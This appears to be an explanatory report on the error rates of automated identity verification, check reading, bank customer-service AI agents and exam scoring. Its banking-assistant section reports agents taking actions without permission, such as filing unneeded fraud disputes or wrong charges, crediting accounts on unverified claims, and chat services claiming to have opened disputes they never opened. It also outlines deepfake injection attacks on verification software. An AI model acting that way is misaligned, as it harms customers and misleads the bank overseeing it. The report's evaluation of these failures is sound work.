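With Microblink's rates, the bank stops 129 more forgeries and refuses about 2,525 more honest people, or roughly 20 for each extra forgery. It should prefer those rates if an account opened with a forged document costs it more than 20 times as much as a wrong refusal. That is plausible if honest applicants who are refused can have a short video call with an employee instead, but much less plausible if they go without an account. If only 0.1% of applicants used forgeries, the bank would wrongly refuse nearly 200 more people for each extra forgery it stopped.

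Staff would have to review 4,110 refusals in the first case and 1,456 in the second. Most of the people refused in the first case are genuine, so an employee who treats a refusal there as proof of fraud will usually be wrong. Vemury told Nextgov that when a real person fails an online check, it is easy to think the system caught a fraudster.

Allowing retries helps honest applicants whose first picture was blurred, but it also gives forgers more chances to pass. If the rates above applied to a single attempt and each attempt were independent, a forger with five tries would have a 52% chance of getting past Incode's checker and a 4% chance of getting past Microblink's. The real figures should be lower because software will tend to give the same card the same result. They would still be higher than those for one attempt, unless the bank limits retries or notices that the same card has been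 resubmitted.

### Is a live person in front of the camera?

DHS ran two liveness tests. In the active test, six products controlled the whole camera session with live volunteers. In the passive test, 12 products judged pictures taken beforehand. (In the industry, "active" often means that the user has to do something, such as turn her head.) Only one product in each test met all the minimum requirements, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*.

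The successful active product, from Idemia Public Security, rejected 4.8% of genuine users, accepted 3.3% of attacks and took 23 seconds on average. Paravision's passive product rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users and accepted 1.7% of attacks. Eight of the 12 passive products had acceptably low rejection rates for genuine users, but 11 of the 12 accepted too many attacks, possibly partly because of lenient settings.

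Identy.io's product was the only one of the 18 that accepted no attacks, but it rejected 6% of genuine users, just over the 5% limit. The company's announcement, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), gives rejection rates of 3.4% on Android phones and about 6% on iPhones, so by these figures the product met the limit only on Android.

DHS grouped the attacks into three classes by how much equipment and effort they take. Attacks that are harder to prepare aren't always harder to detect. Aware, the only company known to have entered both tests, says its passive product blocked every attack in the most demanding class, according to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track*. That product still missed the overall limit, so it must have accepted some of the simpler fakes.

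The 2024 round tested six active and 15 passive products, with about 660 volunteers and more than 1,200 attacks. Active products rejected between 3.5% and 58.6% of genuine users, so none met the 3% limit that applied at the time, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*. The median passive product rejected no genuine users, but the worst rejected 38%. Four of the 21 products stopped every attack, while one accepted 88% of the attacks that used screens and printouts.

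A trend is hard to see in these results. DHS relaxed the limit on false rejections from 3% to 5%, and Idemia's 4.8% rate would have failed under the old limit. One product stopped every attack in the later round, compared with four in the earlier one, but the attacks may have been harder and the entrants weaker.

### The whole check, on people's own phones

A genuine applicant has to pass every step, so the false rejections add up. DHS combined the 2024 results for the three tests into more than 3,000 possible systems, and only 5% of these accepted genuine applicants at least 90% of the time, Vemury told Nextgov. A system built from the best products of 2025-26, Microblink's document checker and Paravision's face matcher and liveness test, would reject about 3.7% of genuine applicants if the errors were independent and no one had trouble with the pictures.

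People have trouble taking the required pictures at home. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested five complete commercial products with 3,991 people across the United States. The volunteers used their own phones to photograph their identity cards and themselves for each product, in random order. The paper uses animal names in place of the products' real names.

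| Product | False rejection rate | Groups outside the expected range |
|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | Asian American and Pacific Islander participants, rejected less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% | Black participants and those with the darkest skin tones, rejected more often |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | None |

Even the best product rejected one honest person in ten. The rate in a live service could be higher, because the results leave out everyone who gave up before trying all five products, and those people may have been less comfortable with the technology. It could also be lower, because participants never learned whether they had passed, and in a real application some of those who failed would have tried again and succeeded. Current versions may also do better, since the study took place between August 2023 and April 2024.

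The published results also omit how many fraudulent attempts were accepted, although the researchers included known ones so that a vendor couldn't tune its product to let everyone through. Without that number, it's unclear whether Marmot rejected the fewest people because it was more accurate or because its vendor had set it to be lenient.

Fatima and colleagues tested whether each product treated groups equally by resampling the participants 1,000 times and recording how much the groups' rejection rates varied by chance. They called a product inequitable if a group's actual rate fell outside the resulting range. This range was 6.4% to 22.2% for Badger, so one group could be rejected more than three times as often as another without the product failing the test. Only 576 participants were in the group with the darkest skin tones, and three other products had rejection rates for this group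 that were close to the upper limit. Finding no significant difference for these products is weak evidence that they treat groups equally.

Fatima and colleagues could not yet say which step caused the differences, but the DHS tests give some clues. In the 2024 face-matching test, which used carefully taken selfies, Black participants had the highest median false rejection rate of any racial group, at only 0.35%. Ordinary selfies caused more trouble at the extraction step, where some combinations of product and phone made more errors for men, people over 60 and those with the darkest skin. In the 2025-26 round, a couple of products also had more trouble extracting document portraits for some groups.

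Age made a much bigger difference in the liveness test. In 2024, active products rejected 9% of volunteers aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 and over. A bank that checked only its face matcher for bias would miss this difference.

Once a service is running, its operator may not know its failure rate. Vendors often rely on their customers to tell them how much fraud gets through and how many real people the system blocks, Vemury said. When an applicant abandons the process, the bank usually can't tell whether she was a fraudster or a real customer who gave up. Even if the bank has to offer her another way to prove her identity, this improves its statistics only if it records the result.

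### Generated and injected fakes

Image generators have made it easier to produce a picture of an identity document, or of a person who doesn't exist. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (2026) tested several open-source generators and concluded that, without modification, they pose a limited threat as a means of forging whole documents. It bases this mainly on services that examine a document's material and texture. People with little technical skill could already use the generators to imitate a document's general appearance, and a checker that looks only at layout and text may accept the result. The study also cites real cases in which people opened accounts with deepfakes or manipulated documents, but it gives no rate for them. Its tests of open-source tools are weak evidence of what a determined criminal could do with other software.

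A deepfake can reach the software in two ways. An attacker can show it to the camera on a screen, which a liveness test may detect. In an injection attack, he bypasses the camera and feeds the false image directly into the data stream, so there may be no screen, paper or mask to detect. The FIDO Alliance treats injection mainly as a problem of securing the connection between the camera and the software that analyzes the picture. It leaves injection to separate rules, which were still in preparation at the time of its 2025 draft.

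The DHS liveness figures cover attacks presented to a camera, so Identy.io's score of zero doesn't apply to injection attacks. Identy.io, which sells protection against injection, calls it the fast-growing threat. Incode says its product resisted injection in the DHS document test but publishes no error rate, and Biometric Update's reports on that test mention only document errors and system errors.

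A bank can also look for evidence outside the picture. Fatima and colleagues expect results to improve where a service can check a license against the issuing motor vehicle department's records. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* recommends comparing several documents from the same applicant and looking closely at details that nobody can verify. A forger then needs consistent records as well as a convincing image, although a stolen identity may supply many of those records.

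## How often do machines misread a check or accept a forged one?

Commercial check readers of the late 1990s misread about 1% of checks, roughly as many as a human operator. They kept errors this low by passing the hardest 15% to 40% of checks to staff. Software can also read the amount on a forged check perfectly and still pay the wrong person, so reading tests are of little use for estimating how many forged checks get through.

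### From photograph to deposit

When a customer photographs a check, the software first tests whether the pictures of the front and back are usable. According to the Federal Reserve's *From Teller to Mobile*, a guide for banks, this test includes checking that the printed bank line is legible and that the back is properly endorsed. If a picture fails, the customer must retake it.

The software then reads the bank line, the row of digits along the bottom that identifies the bank and the account. Printers use magnetic ink for this line, which a bank's scanners can sense, but a phone camera records only how the digits look. The number that identifies the bank ends in a digit computed from the other eight, so a simple calculation can detect many misreadings.

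A dollar amount has no such built-in test, but a check states it twice, in figures (the courtesy amount) and in words (the legal amount). If the two conflict, the words prevail, according to *CARLAR Influence* (Choi, Paul and Singh, 2026), a study by researchers at the American bank BNY.

Comparing the amount in figures with the amount in words catches most misreadings if the software reads the two independently. Suppose it misreads the figures on 3% of checks and the words on 5%, and that when it misreads both, the two wrong amounts match once in 100 times. About 8% of checks then go to an operator because the readings differ, and only 1.5 in 100,000 get through with the wrong amount. The bank can also compare both readings with the amount the customer typed in.

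Finally, the software estimates how likely its reading is to be correct. The bank may accept the deposit, refer it to an operator, or place a hold, taking the check but delaying the customer's access to the money.

### Thirty years of check reading

American banks have used a neural network to read checks since June 1996, and by 1998 it was reading millions a day. AT&T researchers built the system around LeNet-5, a network trained on about 500,000 images of characters, and the equipment maker NCR put it into its check-reading machines. The system read only the amount written in numerals.

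The system first looks for areas that might contain the amount. This is easy on a personal check, although the handwriting is hard to read. Business checks have legible print, but the system must distinguish the amount from check numbers, dates and "not to exceed" limits. The software then cuts each area into pieces of ink, keeping several possible cuts in case two zeros touch. LeNet-5 gives each piece a penalty for every character it might be. A set of rules removes strings that can't be an amount, and the system chooses the remaining string with the lowest total penalty.

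Its confidence depends on how well the other possible readings score:

confidence in an amount = Σ e^(−penalty) over all ways of reading that amount ÷ Σ e^(−penalty) over all valid readings.

If the only candidates are $100, with a penalty of 0.5, and $700, with a penalty of 3.5, the confidence in $100 is 95%. If the penalty for $700 is 1.5, that confidence drops to 73%, and the check should probably go to an operator.

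Banks considered a reader economically viable if it could read half of all checks with under 1% error and leave the rest to operators. Engineers wrote this as 50% correct, 49% referred and 1% wrong. The new system did much better on 646 machine-printed business checks:

| | Correct | Referred | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of those read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks' minimum | 50% | 49% | 1% | 2.0% |
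| Previous system | 68% | 31% | 1% | 1.4% |
| System with LeNet-5 | 82% | 17% | 1% | 1.2% |

Operators had to handle 17% of the checks rather than 31%, but the share in the "wrong" column did not improve. The error rate is imprecise, because 1% of 646 checks is only about six, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2%. The test didn't include handwritten checks.

The French company A2iA sold check readers that handled both handwriting and print, and read the amount in words as well as in figures. According to Anisimov, Augustin and colleagues (1999), the readers recognized 80% to 90% of checks, but in production they accepted only 60% to 75%, with close to 1% misread. If the first range describes the software when it had to produce a reading for every check, it would have misread 10% to 20% of them, and rejecting 25% to 40% of checks would have removed most of those errors.

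Two years later, Gorski, Anisimov and Augustin (2001), in *Industrial bank check processing*, reported that A2iA's reader accepted 65% to 85% of documents, still with about 1% misread. More than 100 large sites in five countries were using it on over 10 million documents a day. At that volume, cutting referrals by one percentage point means operators handle 100,000 fewer documents a day. Some of the gain may have come from easier documents, since the mix included deposit slips and money orders. People who worked on the product wrote both reports.

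Referral doesn't remove every error either. If operators misread 1% of the 17% of checks that the LeNet-5 system refers, they add about 0.2 percentage points to its 1% error rate. They may misread more, because these are the hardest checks.

### What newer models get wrong

More recent research has mostly tested how well models read checks without an operator's help. The best network in *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025) misread 3.3% of handwritten dollar amounts. A2iA's 1% error rate from 2001 isn't directly comparable, because it depended on referring difficult cases to an operator. Nearly all of the network's mistakes were plausible amounts, and only 0.06% of its answers contained an impossible leading zero, which software could easily flag. Mistakes also vary greatly in size. In a typical run, the largest error by one of the weaker programs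 was about $61,000.

General language models that accept images can read a check without special training. Halder, Tong and Wu (2025), researchers at U.S. Bank, tested GPT-4 on 110 American checks from the internet, some of them damaged or counterfeit, in *Check Field Detection Agent (CFD-Agent)*. They measured the character error rate, which is the number of characters that GPT-4 changed, dropped or added, divided by the length of the correct text. It averaged 5% for the amount in figures, 6% for the amount in words and 13% for the bank line.

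GPT-4 read both kinds of amount without a mistake on at least half of the checks. But it got at least one character wrong in more than half of the bank lines, even though their typeface was designed for machines to read. Halder and colleagues think that GPT-4 has trouble with long strings. A bank using such a model would do better to leave this line to its existing readers.

Models released in 2025 read amounts better but still made many mistakes elsewhere on the check. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) at the insurer John Hancock gave five commercial systems 750 computer-generated checks and asked for the payee, amount, date and bank. They scored each field from 0 to 1, deducting for wrong or missing values. The systems scored 0.87 to 0.99 on the amount but got all four fields right on only 15% to 45% of the checks.

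Dates caused many of the errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 304 correct dates and 686 wrong ones, because it listed anything on the check that looked like a date. Five attempts to improve the instructions raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on dates only from about 79% to 81%. A wrong date is usually less serious than a wrong amount, so the share of checks with all four fields right understates how well these systems would handle deposits.

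A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL, got all four fields right on 89% of the checks after training on about 3,000 similar ones. But a model trained on a narrow set of examples can fail on different ones. When Patel and colleagues gave a version of this model 400 Indian checks, it returned the same date, 06/05/2024, for all of them. Every check in its training set was from 2024. Its overall score fell from 0.98 to 0.59, and a bank that tested it only on checks like those in its training set would have missed this drop.

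### When a model makes two amounts agree

A language model that sees the whole check may not read the amount in figures and the amount in words independently. Choi and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 722 checks from three public collections on which the two amounts differed. The models reported the same amount for both on 4% to 10% of the checks, depending on the model and the collection. Software that compares the two answers would miss these mismatches, which can be a sign of fraud.

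Choi and colleagues then covered the figures on 124 of these checks with a black box and left the words visible. GPT-4.1 reported matching amounts on 71% of them, and Claude on 52%. The models may have inferred the hidden number from the words, though the experiment doesn't prove it. If they did, glare across the figures in a phone photo might have a similar effect.

False agreement was less common when the model read the figures from a small crop and the words from the full picture. In a larger set of 243 checks, including some with an amount marked as blank, it fell from between 5% and 6% to below 2%. Given a picture of ten worked examples, GPT-4.1 got both amounts right on 74% of checks, up from 65%, but its rate of false agreement rose from 3% to nearly 10%. The same examples made Claude more accurate and almost eliminated its false agreement. A bank that changes its instructions to a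 model therefore needs to measure false agreement separately from overall accuracy.

The older readers depended on a useful confidence score, and the language models' own scores failed at this task. Choi and colleagues asked each model how confident it was in its reading of the figures and accepted answers at 90% or above. In separate runs, they used the confidence from Azure OCR, Microsoft's text-recognition software. The 243 checks would have been divided as follows:

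| Run | Accepted, correct | Referred | Accepted, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, own confidence | 54.4% | 14.4% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, Azure OCR confidence | 57.2% | 42.0% | 0.8% |
| Claude, own confidence | 23.5% | 33.7% | 42.8% |
| Claude, Azure OCR confidence | 58.4% | 39.1% | 2.5% |

Choi and colleagues chose checks with conflicting or blank amounts and counted a blank as zero, so these error rates are not typical. The runs also extracted the amounts in different ways, so confidence doesn't explain the whole gap between them. But within each run that used a model's own confidence, the accepted answers were less accurate than the full set. For GPT-4.1, accuracy was 67.9% on the full set and 63.5% on the accepted answers. With Azure OCR's confidence, accuracy rose from 92.2% to 98.6%, close to the banks' minimum from the 1990s even though these checks were unusually difficult.

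### Reading correctly doesn't stop fraud

A thief can change the payee or amount on a real check, print a counterfeit with somebody's real account number, forge a signature on a stolen blank check, or deposit a genuine check twice. Software may read every word on such a check correctly and find nothing wrong. Comparing the amount in figures with the amount in words detects a change only if the thief altered one and not the other.

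The bank therefore needs evidence besides the picture of the check. With positive pay, a business sends its bank a list of the checks it has written, and the bank compares each arriving check with the list. Software can also compare the signature and layout with the customer's earlier checks. The bank that takes the deposit often can't do this, because the account belongs to a customer of another bank. A bank that searches only its own records also won't notice that somebody has already deposited the same check elsewhere. For this reason, the Federal Reserve recommends that banks share data.

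None of the reading tests above measured how often software accepts a forged check. Halder and colleagues included counterfeits, but scored only how well their system found and read the fields. The available loss figures are too rough to calculate that rate from. The Federal Reserve's *Check Fraud Mitigation Toolkit* puts US losses from check fraud at billions of dollars a year, and describes a significant rise even though people write fewer checks. Credit Union Business' *The art of combating check fraud without compromising customer experience* reports that Americans wrote 14 billion checks in 2018 and 11.2 billion in 2021, and cites a US Treasury figure of a 385% increase in check fraud since the pandemic.

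At the 2021 volume, each billion dollars of losses equals about nine cents per check. Calculating a false acceptance rate from losses would require knowing how many bad checks criminals tried to deposit and how large they were. Some of the losses begin before anyone photographs a check. The Federal Reserve's *Check Fraud* links the crime to scams and to new-account fraud, in which a criminal passes identity verification and gains an account to deposit into.

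### What a photograph hides from a teller

A teller can feel the paper and put the check under an ultraviolet scanner. As with identity cards, a phone photo allows neither test, and the object photographed may not be a check. In *Combating Deposit Fraud*, the Federal Reserve advises banks to look for cracks or lines across the image, which can mean that the customer photographed a picture of a check. It also advises them to look for missing security features on the back and for endorsements whose wording or signature matches an earlier fraud.

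The teller's advantage depends on training, because at a branch the teller has to notice an alteration. Software can use information that a teller rarely has, such as whether the customer has used the phone before, whether the phone has been used to open an unusual number of accounts, and whether it is far from its usual location. For mobile deposits, the Federal Reserve also suggests a low limit for new users that rises as the bank comes to trust them, which caps the loss from each forgery that gets through.

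### Holds on genuine deposits

A common sign of fraud is a deposit followed by a rapid withdrawal. A hold on the deposit gives the bank that the check is drawn on time to reject it before the money is gone. Holds also delay honest customers, who may need the money for rent.

Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 deposits are fraudulent, and that software flags 90 of them along with 1% of the genuine ones. It would flag 1,089 deposits, of which 999, or 92%, would be genuine. If the bank automatically held every flagged deposit, it would delay about 11 honest customers for each fraud it stopped.

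Suppose an employee then reviews each flagged deposit, releasing 95% of the genuine ones and, by mistake, 10% of the fraudulent ones. Holds on genuine deposits fall from 999 to about 50, but nine more frauds get through. At three minutes per deposit, the reviews take about 54 hours. Whether they are worthwhile depends on how much a fraud, a hold and an hour of staff time cost the bank and its customers.

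The Federal Reserve recommends combining software with manual review. A scoring program combines the bank line, the device, the location and any teller notes, and then triggers a hold or a manual review. Limits and holds depend on the customer's risk, and large or unusual deposits at a branch get a second review. Staff also study finished cases for new patterns of fraud, which the bank can use to improve its software and training. The Federal Reserve says that software and manual review detect more fraud together, but its guides give no detection or false-alarm rates. It bases them on interviews with industry experts, public research and its own staff's expertise.

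Manual review helps most when the reviewer has more information than the software did. An employee who sees only the same photograph may be no better at spotting a skillful alteration. A phone call to the account holder may establish whether he wrote the check, to whom and for how much.

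## How reliable are assistants that serve bank customers?

On a test of difficult banking requests published in March 2026, the best AI agent completed about a quarter of the tasks. Later that year, the leading model completed about half. Real customers often make simpler requests, such as asking for their balance. The evidence from live service consists mainly of complaints, usage counts and a vendor's survey, none of which provides a failure rate.

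### Handling a disputed charge

Suppose a customer tells her bank's assistant that she doesn't recognize a $240 charge on her credit card. The assistant has to confirm who she is, find the bank's policy, decide what it allows, make the changes through software tools, and tell her what it has done. It can fail at any of these steps.

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on customer requests at a fictional bank. Before opening a customer's records, the agent must ask her for identifying details and confirm that she gets two of these four right: date of birth, email address, phone number and postal address. A thief with her wallet could pass this check by reading her date of birth and address from her driver's license.

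The assistant then looks for the policy on disputes. Simple chatbots that follow fixed rules may recognize a dispute only if the customer uses certain words, according to *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023), a report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). An assistant built on a language model depends less on exact wording, but it still has to work out how the policy affects her other requests. In one of Shi and colleagues' tasks, the customer disputes a charge and also asks for a higher credit limit. The bank automatically refuses an increase while a dispute is pending, so the order matters, but many agents handled the requests in the order the customer gave them.

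The customer may also be mistaken or lying. In another task, the agent opens a dispute, and the bank's system shows that the dispute is under review. The customer then claims that the bank has approved all her disputes and asks for the money. Many agents credited her account without checking her claim.

An assistant can also do too much. *τ-knowledge*, an update from Sierra, the customer-service software company that developed the test, describes models that take the right actions and then take others without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only needed a new card. An unnecessary dispute can prevent the customer from closing a credit card account, because the fictional bank won't close one while a dispute is pending. Wrong charges were the most common violation in Rabanser and colleagues' tests of agents.

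At the last step, the assistant may say it has done something when it hasn't. In January 2023, a customer complained to the CFPB that a bank's chat service had promised to open a dispute and give conditional credit within 48 hours, but had done neither. A second agent confirmed that the first had not opened the dispute and promised to open it, but could not give a case number. Two days later the dispute was still not open, and the customer was chatting with a third agent. It is unclear whether these agents were software or people working from a script, but in either case a customer who believes her dispute is open has no reason to pursue it and may miss the deadline. A bank could catch many of these failures automatically by comparing the promises in its chat transcripts with the disputes in its records.

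### A fictional bank with 698 documents

The test, τ-Banking, extends τ-bench from shops and airlines to a bank with 698 documents in 21 product categories. Language models drafted the documents from a structured list of products, fees and rules, and people edited them. Some are help pages for customers and others are internal procedures. The agent starts with 14 tools. Another 51 appear only in the documents, so the agent has to find the procedure for replacing a credit card, for example, before it can replace one.

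The 97 tasks require an average of 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls each, and the longest takes 33 calls. In one task, a customer wants to close a savings account, open a business checking account, close a personal checking account and open a new savings account, in that order. Closing any account first would make the customer ineligible for the business account. Closing the personal checking account before opening the new savings account would leave the customer with only a 12-day-old account, when the rules require one at least 14 days old. The agent has to find these rules in separate documents, explain them to a customer who objects, and open both new accounts before closing the old ones.

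GPT-5.2 plays the customer and can be instructed to introduce complications partway through. For example, if the agent freezes all three of a customer's debit cards, the customer may then say that one has turned up in a jacket pocket. As in τ-bench, the agent passes only if the final database is correct. An agent that claims to have opened a required dispute but hasn't will fail, because the record is missing. An agent can also fail for an omission the customer would never notice, such as not logging the identity check.

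Some answer keys in τ-bench were faulty, but Shi and colleagues had their tasks checked carefully. Two reviewers who had not written the tasks checked each one and worked through a correct solution by hand. Two annotators then examined 194 conversations and found only four in which the simulated customer made a mistake that could cause a competent agent to fail. But the simulated customers don't differ in expertise or write in slang or broken English, so real customers may be harder to serve.

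### How the first agents did

The best agent, GPT-5.2 set to reason at length, passed 25.5% of the tasks on a single attempt. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 24.7%. With only 97 tasks, the margin of error on each figure is about seven percentage points, so the results don't show which was better. Both had only a 9.3% probability of passing the same task on all four attempts, a measure called pass^4. GPT-5.2 with a different search method had the highest pass^4 of any combination, at 13.4%.

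The published figures for one to four attempts also reveal how many tasks each agent passed every time, some of the time or never:

| Successes in four attempts | GPT-5.2, searching for documents | Claude Opus 4.5, given the right documents |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 tasks | 26 tasks |
| 3 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 14 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 12 |
| 0 | 59 | 43 |

GPT-5.2 was consistent on 68 tasks, passing nine and failing 59, but a bank could benefit from this consistency only if it could tell in advance which nine the agent would pass. On the other 29 tasks, one success would be weak evidence that the next attempt would succeed.

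Finding the documents was only part of the difficulty. When Shi and colleagues gave each agent exactly the documents it needed, the best score rose to 39.7%. The agent with that score, Claude Opus 4.5, still failed 43 tasks on every attempt. When agents received the entire collection at once, the top score was about 12%. Agents with no documents passed about 2% of tasks.

The researchers used language models to explain the failed runs and sort them into types. About 23% of the failures involved inefficient searching or unwarranted assumptions. In one task, a customer asked which account paid the best referral bonus, and many agents assumed she meant credit cards. Another 14.5% came from misjudging how products interact, 5% from doing things in the wrong order and 4% from believing the customer too readily. These categories cover less than half of the failures. The percentages are rough because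 the models that sorted the failures can make mistakes.

The scores also don't reflect how long a customer has to wait, because the simulated customers don't give up. In its best run, GPT-5.2 took 26 minutes per task, with a typical wait of three minutes for each reply, and many real customers would have given up. Claude Opus 4.5 took about three minutes per task and 21 seconds per reply.

### Scores since March 2026

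| Tester | Best model | One attempt | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| Sierra, a few months later | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% |
| Artificial Analysis, later in 2026 | Qwen3.8 Max | 51.3% | Not published |

Sierra points out that pass^4 more than doubled between the first two rows, but it rose by only about half from the best March score of 13.4%. GPT-5.5 made fewer than half as many searches per task as GPT-5.2 because its queries were more precise. Sierra also let each model choose among several search methods in the later test, which may explain some of the gain.

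The newest scores come from Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a leaderboard run independently of Sierra. Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 are within a percentage point of Qwen3.8 Max, too close to rank. Part of the rise in scores since GPT-5.5 may come from changes to the test. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis adopted a newer version of τ-Banking and upgraded the models that grade its tests, which it said raised scores slightly. It later replaced τ-Banking in its main index with another test, so some of the strongest recent models may never have been tested on τ-Banking.

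A bank would also want to know whether Qwen3.8 Max can repeat its successes. In March, agents that searched for their own documents had a pass^4 (the share of tasks completed in all four attempts) between 18% and 54% of their single-attempt score. If Qwen3.8 Max falls in the same range, its pass^4 is between 9% and 28%.

### Why this is not the failure rate for balance inquiries

The tasks deliberately steer conversations toward unusual cases, so these results don't mean that a bank's assistant gets half of its customers' questions wrong. A balance inquiry, for example, needs only an identity check and a lookup. Leading models also pass more than 80% of the older shop, airline and telephone tasks, according to Sierra.

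The failures that Shi and colleagues describe mostly involve choosing among products, putting requests in order or guessing what a vague customer meant. A customer who asks for her checking balance gives the agent few chances to make these mistakes, so her request probably fails less often than a calculation from the average task would suggest. If every tool call were equally likely to fail, a success rate of 25.5% over 9.5 calls would mean that each call succeeded about 87% of the time, and an inquiry needing two calls would fail one time in four.

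τ-Banking couldn't measure the failure rate on balance inquiries anyway, because the program that grades it looks only at the database. An agent that tells a customer she has $1,900 when she has $900 leaves the database exactly as it should be. To catch that error, a bank would have to compare the reply with the account.

An assistant's overall failure rate depends heavily on the mix of requests it receives. Suppose it fails on 1% of simple requests and 50% of complicated ones. If 50 of 1,000 conversations are complicated, it fails in about 35, including 25 of the complicated ones. If 200 are complicated, it fails in 108. The overall rate roughly triples without any change in the assistant, so a bank that adds services to its assistant could see the failure rate rise even as the underlying model improves.

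### What customers told the regulator

About 98 million people, or 37% of the US population, used a bank's chatbot in 2022, and all ten of the largest American commercial banks had one, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Its June 2023 report, based on public complaints and a market review, concluded that chatbots may help with basic inquiries but become less effective as problems get more complex.

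Several people described what the CFPB calls "doom loops", in which a chatbot repeats the same unhelpful replies and offers no way to reach a person. One person had received a debt collection notice from a company where they had no account. The company's chat kept repeating the same questions, followed by an instruction to log in. Another had a credit card payment due that day and expected a late fee because the virtual assistant "kept sending me in circles". A third never got past the question of which account the inquiry was about.

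These complaints show that such failures can cost people money, but not how often they happen. The CFPB chose them as illustrations, and it doesn't know how many similar conversations ended well. The complaints date from 2020 to early 2023, when much of the industry still used chatbots that followed fixed rules. The report also warns that language models give wrong answers, but the studies it cites tested general chatbots such as early versions of ChatGPT and Bard, not banks' own assistants.

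Better models should therefore have reduced some of these problems, such as the failure to recognize a dispute described in ordinary words. They don't necessarily remove the loops, because a customer can leave one only if the bank gives her a way out. In Shi and colleagues' fictional bank, an agent must normally try to handle any request it classifies as one it can handle, and may transfer a customer who wants a person only after she has asked four times. An agent that misclassifies a request could follow this policy perfectly and still keep her in a loop.

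### Usage figures and withdrawn assistants

According to the CFPB, Bank of America announced in October 2022 that nearly 32 million customers had used its assistant Erica in more than 1 billion interactions. That is about 31 interactions per customer over four years. Many customers came back, but the total doesn't measure how many got what they wanted. A customer who has to ask the same question three times may add more to it than one who gets the right answer at once.

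A resolution rate has the same flaw as containment if the bank counts every conversation in which the customer stopped asking, because some of those customers may still be waiting for a dispute that nobody opened. If the bank counts only logged-in customers, it will leave out the person with the debt collection notice, who had no account. An average can also hide worse service for some groups. The CFPB says chatbots more often fail to resolve the problems of people with limited English or limited access to technology.

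Banks' decisions to withdraw assistants are also evidence about their reliability. The article *69% of financial institutions have pulled the plug on an AI chatbot*, on the website of KESQ, a California television station, reports a January 2026 survey of more than 500 leaders of financial firms. Sinch, which sells communications services to businesses, ran the survey and wrote the article. Of the firms surveyed, 61% had put an AI communications agent into live use. The most common reasons for withdrawing one were exposure of customer data (27%) and made-up information (21%).

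The article uses 69% in one place as roughly the share of firms with AI agents that have had to withdraw at least one, and in another as the share of agents withdrawn. These shares could be very different. If 100 firms each ran ten agents and 69 firms withdrew one each, 69% of firms but only 6.9% of agents would be affected. The article also doesn't make clear how many withdrawals were permanent, or how many firms brought back human staff.

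Sinch, which sells communications infrastructure, concludes that the trouble often lies in the infrastructure beneath the AI. In its survey, firms with the strictest controls withdrew agents more often, which makes the withdrawal rate hard to read as a measure of quality. Sinch suggests that a low rate may reflect poor monitoring. For example, a careful bank might shut down its assistant after a single data leak in a million conversations, while a careless bank might keep a worse one running because nobody checks its answers.

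## How reliable is AI that scores, supervises or helps with exams?

On the 2024 Texas school tests, an automated engine gave short answers the same score as a person 87% of the time, slightly more often than two people agreed with each other. On essays, its score for ideas differed from the human score by at least two points out of six in roughly one case in ten. General language models have matched examiners closely on practice papers for British school exams, but much less closely on university essays. Cheating may be so rare that most of the candidates flagged by software that watches for it are innocent.

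### How an engine learns to score

A scoring engine learns from answers that people have already scored. To develop the engine for its STAAR tests, Texas collected 3,000 answers that had gone through two rounds of human scoring, according to The Texas Tribune (2024). The engine measures features of each answer, such as spelling, grammar, sentence variety and meaning, and learns how those features relate to the scores people gave.

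An essay can earn up to six points for ideas and four for conventions such as grammar. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes two models for each score, one that predicts the first human reader's score and one that predicts the second's. The scoring engine combines their predictions into a total, much as the state adds two readers' scores. Engineers retrained the models on answers from that spring's tests.

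The state judges the engine by comparing how often it matches a human scorer with how often two human scorers match each other. On short answers, the engine matched the human score 87.1% of the time, compared with 84.8% for two people. The engine's figure may be slightly too high, because about a quarter of the answers in the sample were also used to train it. Human agreement is also a modest standard for essays, because two readers scoring ideas from 0 to 3 gave the same score on only 60% to 69% of them.

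### What a high agreement score can hide

Exact agreement treats a one-point gap and a six-point gap alike. Most studies therefore also report quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which gives large gaps more weight by squaring them:

QWK = 1 − (average squared gap between the two markers ÷ average squared gap under random pairing of their scores).

A QWK of 1 means identical scores, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose a teacher gives four essays 0, 2, 4 and 6, and an engine gives them 0, 2, 4 and 4. They differ only on the last essay, by two points, so the average squared gap is 4 ÷ 4 = 1. If each of the teacher's scores is paired with each of the engine's, the average squared gap across the 16 pairs is 8. QWK is therefore 1 − 1/8, or 0.875.

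Suppose two engines each score 1,000 essays, and random pairing again gives an average squared gap of 8. The first engine is one point off on 360 essays and right on the rest. The second is right on 990 essays but gives a zero to ten that deserve a six, perhaps because its training set had no essays written that way. The average squared gap is 0.36 for both, so both have a QWK of about 0.96, even though pupils would much prefer the first engine.

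For ideas, the engine in the Texas results had a good QWK on all eight essay questions (0.86 to 0.92), but its scores were still two or more points off on 7% to 13% of the essays.

### Texas sends doubtful answers to people

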